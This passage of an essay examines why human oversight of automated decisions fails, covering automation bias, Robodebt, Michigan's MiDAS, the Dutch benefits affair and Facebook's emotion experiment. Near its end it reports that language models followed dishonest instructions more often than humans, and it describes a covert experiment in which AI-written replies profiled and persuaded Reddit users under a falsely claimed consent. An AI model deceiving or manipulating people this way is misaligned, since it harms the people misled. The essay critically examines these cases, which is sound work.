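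California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. It takes effect in July 2027. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, and must tell the employee in writing that this happened and whom to contact. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion.

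The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets the person who corroborates the machine's result use the same data as the machine. If a broken warehouse scanner records a worker as idle for two hours, a manager who checks its log will find two idle hours and may honestly confirm the dismissal. He would learn that the scanner was broken only if he asked the worker, which the law permits but does not require. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) adds that nobody has defined "primarily relies". But once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline an employee, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the system, which is an important help to employees. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which a large company would hardly notice unless there were many violations or a court also awarded damages.

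### How people treat a machine's advice

Laws like these assume that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people watch a set of gauges while doing a tracking task, rather like pilots. Some had a computer that told them when to act, which was usually right but sometimes gave a wrong instruction. Cummings reports that 39 of 40 people followed wrong instructions, although they could have checked them against the gauges. People with the computer also missed events it failed to mention, and people without one did better at watching the gauges.

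The volunteers in that experiment were not professional pilots, and nobody's life depended on them, but later experiments have found the same tendency in doctors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Experience gave some protection, though even the most experienced radiologists fell from about 82% to about 45%.

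Doctors make similar mistakes with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others. All 44 had already been trained to use AI, including how to assess its output critically. Warnings and courses may still help, but they evidently do not solve the problem.

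These experiments do not show how often people accept bad advice at work, because the researchers planted far more errors than a good program would make. Rarer errors might do less harm in total, but they could also be harder to catch, because an official who has found the program right 500 times in a row has little reason to expect it to be wrong the next time.

Rank and reputation can make people defer to a machine's user even when their own information is better. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Two other American warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that they did not dispute the Vincennes' identification because their captains thought its advanced Aegis system gave its crew information that they lacked. One officer recalled that they had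 called the Vincennes "Robocruiser". Aegis had not made the identification alone. Cummings explains that a poor display left the crew to work out for themselves whether the plane was climbing or descending.

### Feeling less responsible

A person may also check a decision less because it no longer feels like hers. Cummings calls any interface or process that lets people distance themselves from what they are doing a "moral buffer", and she feared APACHE could become one for doctors. Another of her examples is a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She worried that such a friendly design would make it easier to forget that the plan was to kill people.

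Cummings based this partly on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which a man in authority told volunteers to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. About 70% refused to continue when the victim was close to them, compared with 35% when he was in another room. This is evidence about physical distance, so she had to infer that a screen or a recommendation has a similar effect. She acknowledged that researchers knew much less about whether people lose their sense of moral responsibility when they act through computers.

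*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, from 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more money for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine. Some wrote explicit rules for it, some chose the examples it would learn from, and some set a goal between accuracy and profit. Only about 12% to 16% of those who set a goal were honest.

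The vaguer instructions seem to have let people get the benefit of a lie without telling one. A minister could do much the same by asking for a program that "maximises recovered overpayments". She would not have to order false demands, and she might sincerely deny wanting them. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants stood to gain only a little money and nobody suffered much from their lies. They also instructed the machine, whereas the official in the benefits office reviews what it has already done.

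Köbis and colleagues also found that language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human helpers did. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. A benefits office used to have hundreds of clerks who might object to an unfair policy, or at least talk about it. If one program replaces them, the minister has fewer people to persuade. This is a reason to keep people in the process even if they are no better than the program at finding mistakes.

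### Taking the blame for the machine

The person in the loop may feel too little responsibility before an accident and be given too much of it afterwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

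On 18 March 2018, for example, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it started predicting her path afresh. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

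Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had programmed that software to wait a second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. Some months earlier it had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

Vasquez had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The investigators concluded that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash. They also named contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures to keep them from becoming complacent. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. A judge gave her three years of supervised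 probation.

Vasquez had one important duty and neglected it, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. It is hard to spend hours in a car that nearly always drives itself and still watch the road as closely as a driver would, and a company testing such cars should have known this. Her fault does not excuse anyone else's, as Ladd argued about programmers and managers. The case fits Elish's description because prosecutors charged only the person closest to the crash, not those who had chosen the software settings and the staffing.

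Agencies could easily create the same arrangement in an office. An official who must approve 300 demands a day has about a minute and a half for each. If one of them ruins a family, her signature will be on it, and her managers can say that a human made the decision.

### What oversight needs in order to work

Ben Green, who researches government algorithms, concluded that requiring people to oversee these algorithms is often worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to do things that, according to the evidence, they mostly cannot do, such as noticing an algorithm's mistakes and overruling it at the right times. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human overseer is supposed to make them safe.

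Green wanted institutions to justify using a program at all, and to produce evidence that their planned form of oversight works, before they use it. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. This seems right, if incomplete. If an agency says that its officials will catch the program's mistakes, it can test those officials on a few hundred old cases with known answers before the program affects anyone's ability to pay rent.

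Some overseers might pass such a test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A program gave the staff a risk score for each child, and they decided whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

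The hotline workers probably did better than the people in Skitka's experiment because they had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records, which gave them grounds for doubting a score. An official who sees only the program's conclusion has no such grounds. She needs the payslips, and preferably the claimant's own account of them, because the claimant may be the only person who knows that her employer reported the wrong month. The right in Article 22 to give one's side of the story therefore shows respect and can also supply a fact that the program lacked.

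She also needs time to read them. If the agency has 100,000 cases a year and each takes half an hour to review, the work takes 50,000 hours, or about 31 officials working 1,600 hours each. At one minute per case, one official could nearly do it all. An agency that employs only one official for this job has in effect decided that nobody will read the files, whatever its policy. Soldiers may have even less time. Cummings writes that operators of American Patriot missiles in the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice of target. The system shot down a British and an American plane, killing three airmen.

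Formal permission to refuse is not enough if refusing takes extra work or displeases a manager. If an official can approve a demand with one click but must write a page to reject it, and her manager counts each rejection as lost savings, she will soon learn to reject only the most obvious mistakes. The agency could reverse this by asking for a short written reason whenever she approves a demand, which would also give the claimant something to dispute. Skitka and colleagues later found that people relied less blindly on automation when they had to justify their work, so this might improve the decisions too.

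Adding a second reviewer is less reliable than it sounds. Cummings cites research showing that people tend to make less effort when they share a task, and therefore recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision. In another experiment by Skitka's group, crews of two made about as many of these errors as people working alone. The AI Act's requirement that two people confirm an identification "separately" may avoid the problem, but only if neither knows the other's answer or assumes the other will catch any mistake.

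Finally, the agency should record how often its officials reject the program's recommendations. Suppose audits show that the program is wrong in 4,000 of its 100,000 cases a year, but officials reject only 100 recommendations. Even if every rejection is correct, they catch only 2.5% of the mistakes. A higher rejection rate would not prove that they were doing well, since they might be rejecting correct recommendations. The agency could check whether officials catch mistakes by secretly adding a few old cases in which the program's answer is known to be wrong. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to the scans.

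### Only machines that are clearly better

Meeting all these conditions is expensive, and human oversight may still fail if the program works so well that people stop paying attention. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues took a stricter position. They argued that, except in special circumstances, people should not use such tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly "better than human" at that kind of decision.

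People tend to check a program less carefully when it is more reliable. In an invented example, one program is wrong in 10% of cases, and its users distrust it enough to catch 70% of its mistakes, which leaves errors in 3% of cases. A second program is wrong in only 5% of cases, but its users relax and catch only 10% of its mistakes, so errors remain in 4.5% of cases, more than with the less reliable program. A third program that is wrong in only 1% of cases would do better than both, even if nobody checked it. This is why Zerilli and colleagues worried most about programs that are reliable enough for people to trust but still make too many mistakes to go unchecked.

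Their rule is more practical because it applies to each part of a job separately. If the agency's program does worse than officials only on claimants with irregular earnings, the agency could give those cases to officials who never see the program's answer, and let the program handle the rest. The officials would then make real decisions and keep the skills they need for appeals.

The rule could exclude useful tools that are no better than people. A program that is no better than a radiologist may still notice tumours that she misses, because it makes different mistakes. She could read the scan first, write down her opinion, and only then look at the program's. This would take longer, but a wrong suggestion could not influence her first reading, and she would have to consider any disagreement explicitly. She might still give in to the program too easily.

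The rule is also hard to apply to decisions made under what Moor called fuzzy standards, such as how many years a man deserves in prison. If a court cannot show that a program is clearly better at such decisions, under the rule it should not use one to recommend a sentence, even if a judge approves the sentence.

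## What automated benefit decisions taught, and at whose cost

Wiener feared that people would learn what their machines were doing too late to stop them. That fear can be tested against three benefit systems: Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system, and the Dutch tax office's pursuit of parents who received childcare benefit. The test is possible because official inquiries, court cases and audits have since established much of what people knew about each system, and when.

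### How the systems decided

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits, going back as far as the 2010–11 tax year. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department checked those reports by taking a person's pay for the whole year from tax records and dividing it equally among 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than what the person had reported for a fortnight, the department asked for evidence that the report was right. Anyone who could not provide it received a demand for repayment.

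Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. While unemployed, she properly receives benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. The system takes the A$26,000 in her tax records for the year, divides it by 26, and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so her true reports look false.

The amount she then appears to owe depends on the benefit rules. In an invented example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$200. Someone earning A$1,000 would lose A$400. The department would conclude that it had overpaid the woman by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and demand A$5,200 that she does not owe. The calculation would have been correct if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The method goes wrong when earnings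 vary, as they do for many people who need benefits.

Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had a similar year. The policy blog Austaxpolicy quotes her evidence that she worked full-time for the first six months of the tax year and then went back to studying.

The department had compared benefit and tax records for years before Robodebt. According to the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. They had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement, according to further extracts published by Self-Employed Australia. Robodebt applied it automatically whenever someone failed to supply other information that the department accepted. The department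 wanted most cases to run online with as little work by officials as possible, and its predicted savings depended on this.

Michigan introduced the MiDAS computer system in late 2013. It decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud, and innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The system's designers meant it to operate without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan.

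MiDAS also produced false accusations by averaging income, though over three months instead of a year. A man who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then lost his job would seem to have earned $400 in each of its 13 weeks. If he claimed benefits for the last nine weeks, he would appear to have been secretly working.

The Dutch system left more to officials. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a program that scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Dual nationality counted as a risk factor, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Officials then decided whether to stop a family's payments and how much to demand back.

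DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a mother called Gerda, whom the tax office accused of fraud. It stopped all her benefits and ordered her and her husband to repay €1,500 a month, which was more than she earned. When they fell behind, penalties raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two young daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families caught up in the childcare benefit affair, though that figure does not show how many they would have removed anyway.

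| | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | MiDAS (Michigan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it decided | Averaged a year's pay over 26 fortnights and treated unexplained differences as debts | A program scored applications for risk; officials stopped payments and demanded money back | Compared wages with claims and found fraud, often with no staff involved |
| Began | Pilot in 2015; online from September 2016 | Harsh recoveries by 2010; risk scoring from 2013 | Late 2013 |
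| First clear warning | Government legal advice in 2014 | National Ombudsman's reports from 2010 | Press reports by 2015 |
| Stopped | November 2019 | Risk scoring by the end of 2020 | Automatic fraud findings in August 2015 |
| People affected | More than 400,000 with unlawful debts | Tens of thousands of parents, and their children | About 40,000 |
| Repaid | A$1.2 billion settlement, including refunds and cancelled debts; another A$475 million agreed in 2025 | Compensation still under way, with a target of the end of 2027 | More than $20.8 million in refunds; $20 million settlement in 2022 |
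| Held responsible | Two officials found corrupt but not prosecuted; 12 public servants found in breach of their code of conduct | The cabinet resigned in 2021; the state has accepted liability to parents | The state paid; no prosecutions known |

### Warnings that came in time

Lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Ministers approved the scheme in March 2015 based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had told colleagues at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew it would.

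By the end of 2016 journalists and claimants were complaining, and in January 2017 the department paused the scheme. Van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment require the people in charge to be able and willing to stop it. The department was plainly able to, but it restarted the scheme after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded in April that it was consistent with the law. The commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. She left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first reply, and the second reply misleadingly described the advice as being about a different proposal from the scheme that went ahead.

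Another check that year was too rushed to be worth much. The government's Digital Transformation Agency got four days instead of four weeks to review the system, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The agency asked that nobody present its work as an endorsement.

About four in five of the reviews took place after the department had already paused the scheme once. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government cites 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the phases that followed. Not every review ended in a debt, but ministers could have spared most of the people the scheme troubled by ending it in January 2017.

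The Dutch government had even longer to act. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports that the National Ombudsman had publicly warned about the government's harsh fraud policy since 2010. The Ombudsman told a parliamentary inquiry that much suffering could have been prevented if ministers and parliament had taken the warnings seriously.

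Michigan's system, MiDAS, fits Wiener's fear better. Local journalists were reporting false accusations by 2015, but MiDAS had already been running for more than a year, and the public learned the scale of the problem only later. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state checked some of them and announced in December 2016 that 93% of the findings it had checked were wrong.

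By then, Australia could have learned the lesson from American newspapers. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings in August 2015, while Australia was still piloting Robodebt. Michigan published the 93% figure a month before Australia paused the scheme. Evidently a society can fail to learn from past harm as well as fail to foresee it, especially if the harm happened in another country.

### What a small check would have shown

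Somebody could have found the main fault in Robodebt by hand before it affected anyone, because the example of the woman who worked for half the year takes a few minutes to work through and needs no data. Such cases were bound to be common. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide, so a student who starts or finishes a course will often have worked for only part of a tax year.

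The department could have measured how common the errors were by picking 50 averaged debts at random and recalculating them from payslips. Michigan could have checked fewer. If 93% of a system's fraud findings are wrong, the chance that five findings picked at random are all correct is less than two in a million. The agency would have needed each person's weekly earnings, which it later complained employers were often slow to provide. But an agency that cannot get weekly wages for five people should not accuse thousands of fraud based on weekly wages.

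A small trial would have helped only if someone had compared the debts with what people really earned. Robodebt began as a pilot, so its managers could claim to have scaled it up gradually, as van de Poel recommends. But a pilot can be judged by the money it recovers, without anyone checking whether that money was owed. If a frightened student pays A$5,200 she does not owe, her payment makes the pilot look like a success.

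The Dutch system would have been harder to test in this way. Officials and judges then read the law so harshly that a family could owe back a whole year's benefit for a small mistake. An auditor who only checked whether officials had applied that rule correctly might have approved demands that ruined people. To see the harm, someone would have had to visit the families six months later, or compare how often officials investigated people with one nationality and people with two.

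Appeals should have revealed the problems in all three places, but they failed in different ways. In Australia, many claimants won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly struck down the use of averaging. But each ruling helped one person, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income. In the Netherlands, the inquiry found that the courts had offered people no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was “blind to the people* (2024). In Michigan, auditors criticised the agency for not properly telling people why it had accused them, which would have made the accusations hard to answer.

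To work, the appeal system would therefore have needed to apply its rulings to similar cases as well as give fair hearings. If the first Australian ruling against averaging had obliged the department to suspend every debt based on the same calculation, one student's appeal could have protected hundreds of thousands of people. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) moves some way towards this by recommending that the tribunal's social security decisions be published when they have wider implications, and that senior officials be told about the important ones. It also recommends that the benefits agency generally stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, that departments publish the rules their programs follow, and that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions.

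### Whether people would have suffered anyway

Many people think the computers were incidental, and blame the officials who hid legal advice and the ministers who wanted savings. A person can divide a salary by 26 without a computer, and the Australian scheme would have been unlawful even if people had done the calculations by hand, because of what it assumed about people's earnings.

The Dutch evidence for this view is strong. *Blind voor mens en recht*, the full report of the Tweede Kamer's inquiry, puts bad choices in making and applying laws first among its conclusions, followed by treating people as fraudsters for small mistakes. The National Ombudsman told the inquiry that "they were not automated decisions", because someone had deliberately made each of them. He was right about the final step. The harsh recoveries also began before the tax office introduced its risk scores, so the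 scores cannot have caused the policy. But they influenced whom it hurt. An official who had just seen a high score may also have been quicker to see fraud in a missing signature, which would be automation bias.

In 2017 the Australian Ombudsman similarly found that a discrepancy rate of 20% was consistent with the department's earlier manual process, Gizmodo Australia reports. Roughly a fifth of the people who received a letter had no debt once they had explained the mismatch. This rate is a poor measure of accuracy because it leaves out everyone who had no debt but could not prove it. Someone who owed nothing but no longer had her payslips from 2011 would have counted as a correctly identified debtor.

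A bad rule does limited damage when people must apply it by hand, because they are slow. Even if the two processes had been equally accurate, Robodebt would have done more harm. Officers reviewing 20,000 files a year would have needed about 57 years to complete the 1.15 million reviews that Robodebt carried out in roughly four. At an error rate of one in five, the officers would have sent unnecessary letters to 4,000 people a year, while Robodebt would have sent them to 230,000 over those four years.

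Officers may also refuse to apply a rule. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt's automation as "extremely rigid", with no way to depart from its rules. An officer who saw from a file that a claimant had become a full-time student in February could have disregarded the averaged figure. The department removed most of the people who might have done so, and part of the saving came from their salaries.

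Michigan comes closest to providing a measurement. The 93% review covered fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself. The state then reviewed cases in which its staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017), in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, reported that it had reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the mistake was averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.

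The comparison is rough because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but it partly supports both sides. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, so the automation probably did make things worse. Even with staff involved, though, nearly half the accusations were wrong, which is still a disgrace, and most of those mistakes came from a rule that staff had applied or at least let through.

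### What the victims got back

Compensation, another of van de Poel's conditions, has been slow and incomplete. Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and agreed in 2020 to a A$1.2 billion settlement. Most of the settlement was refunds of people's own money or cancelled debts, and only about A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a renewed case, which drew on evidence from the Royal Commission. The Royal Commission had also heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

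Dutch parents have mostly had to wait for full compensation. The government pays some at fixed rates, but a family that lost its home may be owed much more, and it takes time to work out how much. In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, found that decisions on parents' actual losses had stalled completely. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that the council stopped fining the benefits office for missing deadlines because the fines did not speed up decisions. A lower court openly disagreed and kept imposing fines of €50 a day, up to €15,000 a case, reasoning that parents otherwise have no way to enforce a judgment.

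A foundation that helps parents document their losses was completing about 300 applications a month by September, but needs at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*.

The government has also paid people it had not wronged. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* describes a family that received about €690,000 because officials assumed that the tax office had stopped its benefits without warning. When government auditors first examined the office's mailing records in 2025, they found that it had warned the mother repeatedly. The newspaper NRC found that thousands of other payments may rest on the same assumption. It is difficult to pay compensation both quickly and accurately, and much more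 so years after the event than it would be at the end of a three-month trial with a few hundred participants.

Children are another group whose losses are hard to compensate. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children whose mother said she had lost two homes because of her debts. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the mother had received €197,092 and the children between €6,000 and €8,000 each. The judges thought the state should have foreseen that such large debts would hurt the whole family. They called the case exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own cases.

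Michigan returned more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it reversed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

### Who answered for it

Establishing who was responsible for Robodebt took much longer than the scheme itself lasted. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate them because it did not expect to find significant new evidence. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* recounts that a former High Court judge reconsidered the matter and concluded that an investigation was in the public interest. The investigation began in April 2025, and in March 2026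 the NACC published findings that two of the six, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the proposal and later became prime minister.

Nobody will stand trial as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission only had to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Much of the best evidence was what the two officials told the commission, which helped explain what happened but which the law bars prosecutors from using against them. The benefits agency took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017. In Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), she used those words to describe the outcome.

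Her disappointment is understandable, but the explanation was worth having. Robodebt passed through two departments and several ministers' offices, so it could easily have become a problem of many hands, in which everyone is slightly involved and nobody can be blamed. Investigators who could demand documents established who had misled whom, and in which month. The Public Service Commission could also impose penalties short of prosecution. By June 2024, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*, it had found that seven current and former public servants had breached their obligations, and its final count was 12.

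The Dutch inquiries spread the blame far more widely. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), the committee that reported in December 2020 found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part. The cabinet resigned the following month, but Mark Rutte, the prime minister, led the next one.

In a letter to the state's auditors, the director of Michigan's unemployment agency, Dale (2023), blamed many of the agency's problems on "a technology system" with a 93% error rate, introduced under a previous governor. She was replacing it with a new one for $78 million. The replacement may well be worth the money, but people decided to run the old system without staff, and Dale does not name them in the letter.

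### A pilot that a city stopped

Amsterdam shows that an agency can find out earlier. From 2021 the city developed Smart Check, a program to select social assistance applications that needed further investigation. The city explains in a public register of government algorithms that it trained the program on past cases, using 15 pieces of information about each applicant. An employee would check every application the program selected. The city also said it would decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for its citizens.

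Tests on old data revealed bias, so the city revised the program and piloted the new version on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the program, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's description of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

Some applicants probably faced an investigation they would otherwise have avoided, and the city spent a lot of time and money on a program it never adopted. These losses are small compared with 400,000 unlawful debts. Amsterdam also learned something that the tests on old data had not revealed, which supports van de Poel's view that people can learn some things about a technology only by using it. But they can learn them by trying it on a few applicants and being truly willing to stop.

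Rotterdam took longer to discontinue its own program for predicting welfare fraud. It did so in 2023, after Lighthouse Reports exposed biases that fell heavily on migrant mothers in poor districts. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified these biases before using the program, by examining the categories it sorted people into and where those categories came from.

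Scrapping a program does not make the older method fair, however. Amsterdam's employees went on choosing whom to investigate, and they may have biases of their own. The city would have to test their decisions as carefully as it tested Smart Check to know whether applicants are now better off.

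## Who answers for tests on people who never agreed

Amsterdam described Smart Check in a public register, so applicants for social assistance could at least find out about the program. Facebook and a group of researchers linked to the University of Zurich each ran an experiment on people who weren't told until afterwards. Although both experiments were deliberate, it was hard to establish who had approved them and who owed the people involved an answer.

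### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts. For one week in January 2012, the company altered that selection for 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between people without direct interaction. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in the journal PNAS as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

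Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of emotional words. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Two control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. The hidden posts stayed on the pages of the friends who wrote them.

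When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. These changes are tiny. The average participant who posted anything wrote about 200 words that week, so the larger change amounts to one missing positive word for every five people. But the researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt, so they could not rule out that a few people who were already unhappy had a much worse week.

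Kramer and his colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. This is a very loose use of the term. A patient who gives informed consent to a drug trial knows that there is a trial, what it might do to her and how to leave it, but Facebook's users knew none of this about the experiment.

The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) compares conflicting accounts of who reviewed the study. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, said its authors had told her Cornell University's ethics board had approved the study as work on an existing dataset. Hancock taught at Cornell, and Guillory had been a doctoral student there. Cornell said its board had found no review necessary because Facebook had run the research independently and Hancock had seen only results. It described the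 two academics' part as initial discussions, analysis and help with the writing, but the paper credits both with designing the research.

Fiske thought that PNAS should not second-guess Cornell's board, and the board thought that the experiment was Facebook's business. Facebook seems to have reviewed the study, but Fiske did not know how. Each institution had a reason to leave the ethical question to another. Cornell may still have followed the rules. VentureBeat reports that Michelle Meyer, a research ethics specialist, agreed that Cornell's board did not have to review the study.

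In July 2014 Inder Verma, the editor-in-chief of PNAS, published an expression of concern about the paper. He defended the decision to print it but said Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The affair also led to an investigation by Britain's Information Commissioner and complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, according to Research Live's *Facebook admits research mistakes*.

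Facebook responded in October with *Research at Facebook*, in which Schroepfer (2014), its chief technology officer, wrote that the company should have considered ways to study the question without an experiment and had more senior people review the plan. He announced that a panel of the company's researchers, engineers, lawyers, and privacy and policy staff would more closely review research on deeply personal subjects such as emotions. He did not promise to ask users' permission first. A panel of employees may well stop a bad study, but it is not an outside forum that can question the company on users' behalf.

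### AI-written persuasion on Reddit

People on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers broke that rule to measure how persuasive language models are. Their unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. For each post, models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model picked one through a knock-out tournament, and a semi-automated account published it. Some replies were based on the post alone. Others came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For a third group, a model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

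404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces one of the prompts used for this profiling. The prompt included the false statement that the users had "provided informed consent". Whoever wrote that evidently knew that consent was an issue.

The personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those from the model trained on successful comments 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. These figures are less impressive than they look. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded the 55% that were later deleted by their authors or someone else. If people who found the replies annoying were more likely to delete their posts, the AI success rates are too high. The human figure also includes hasty comments, whereas each AI reply was selected from 16 candidates before it was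 posted.

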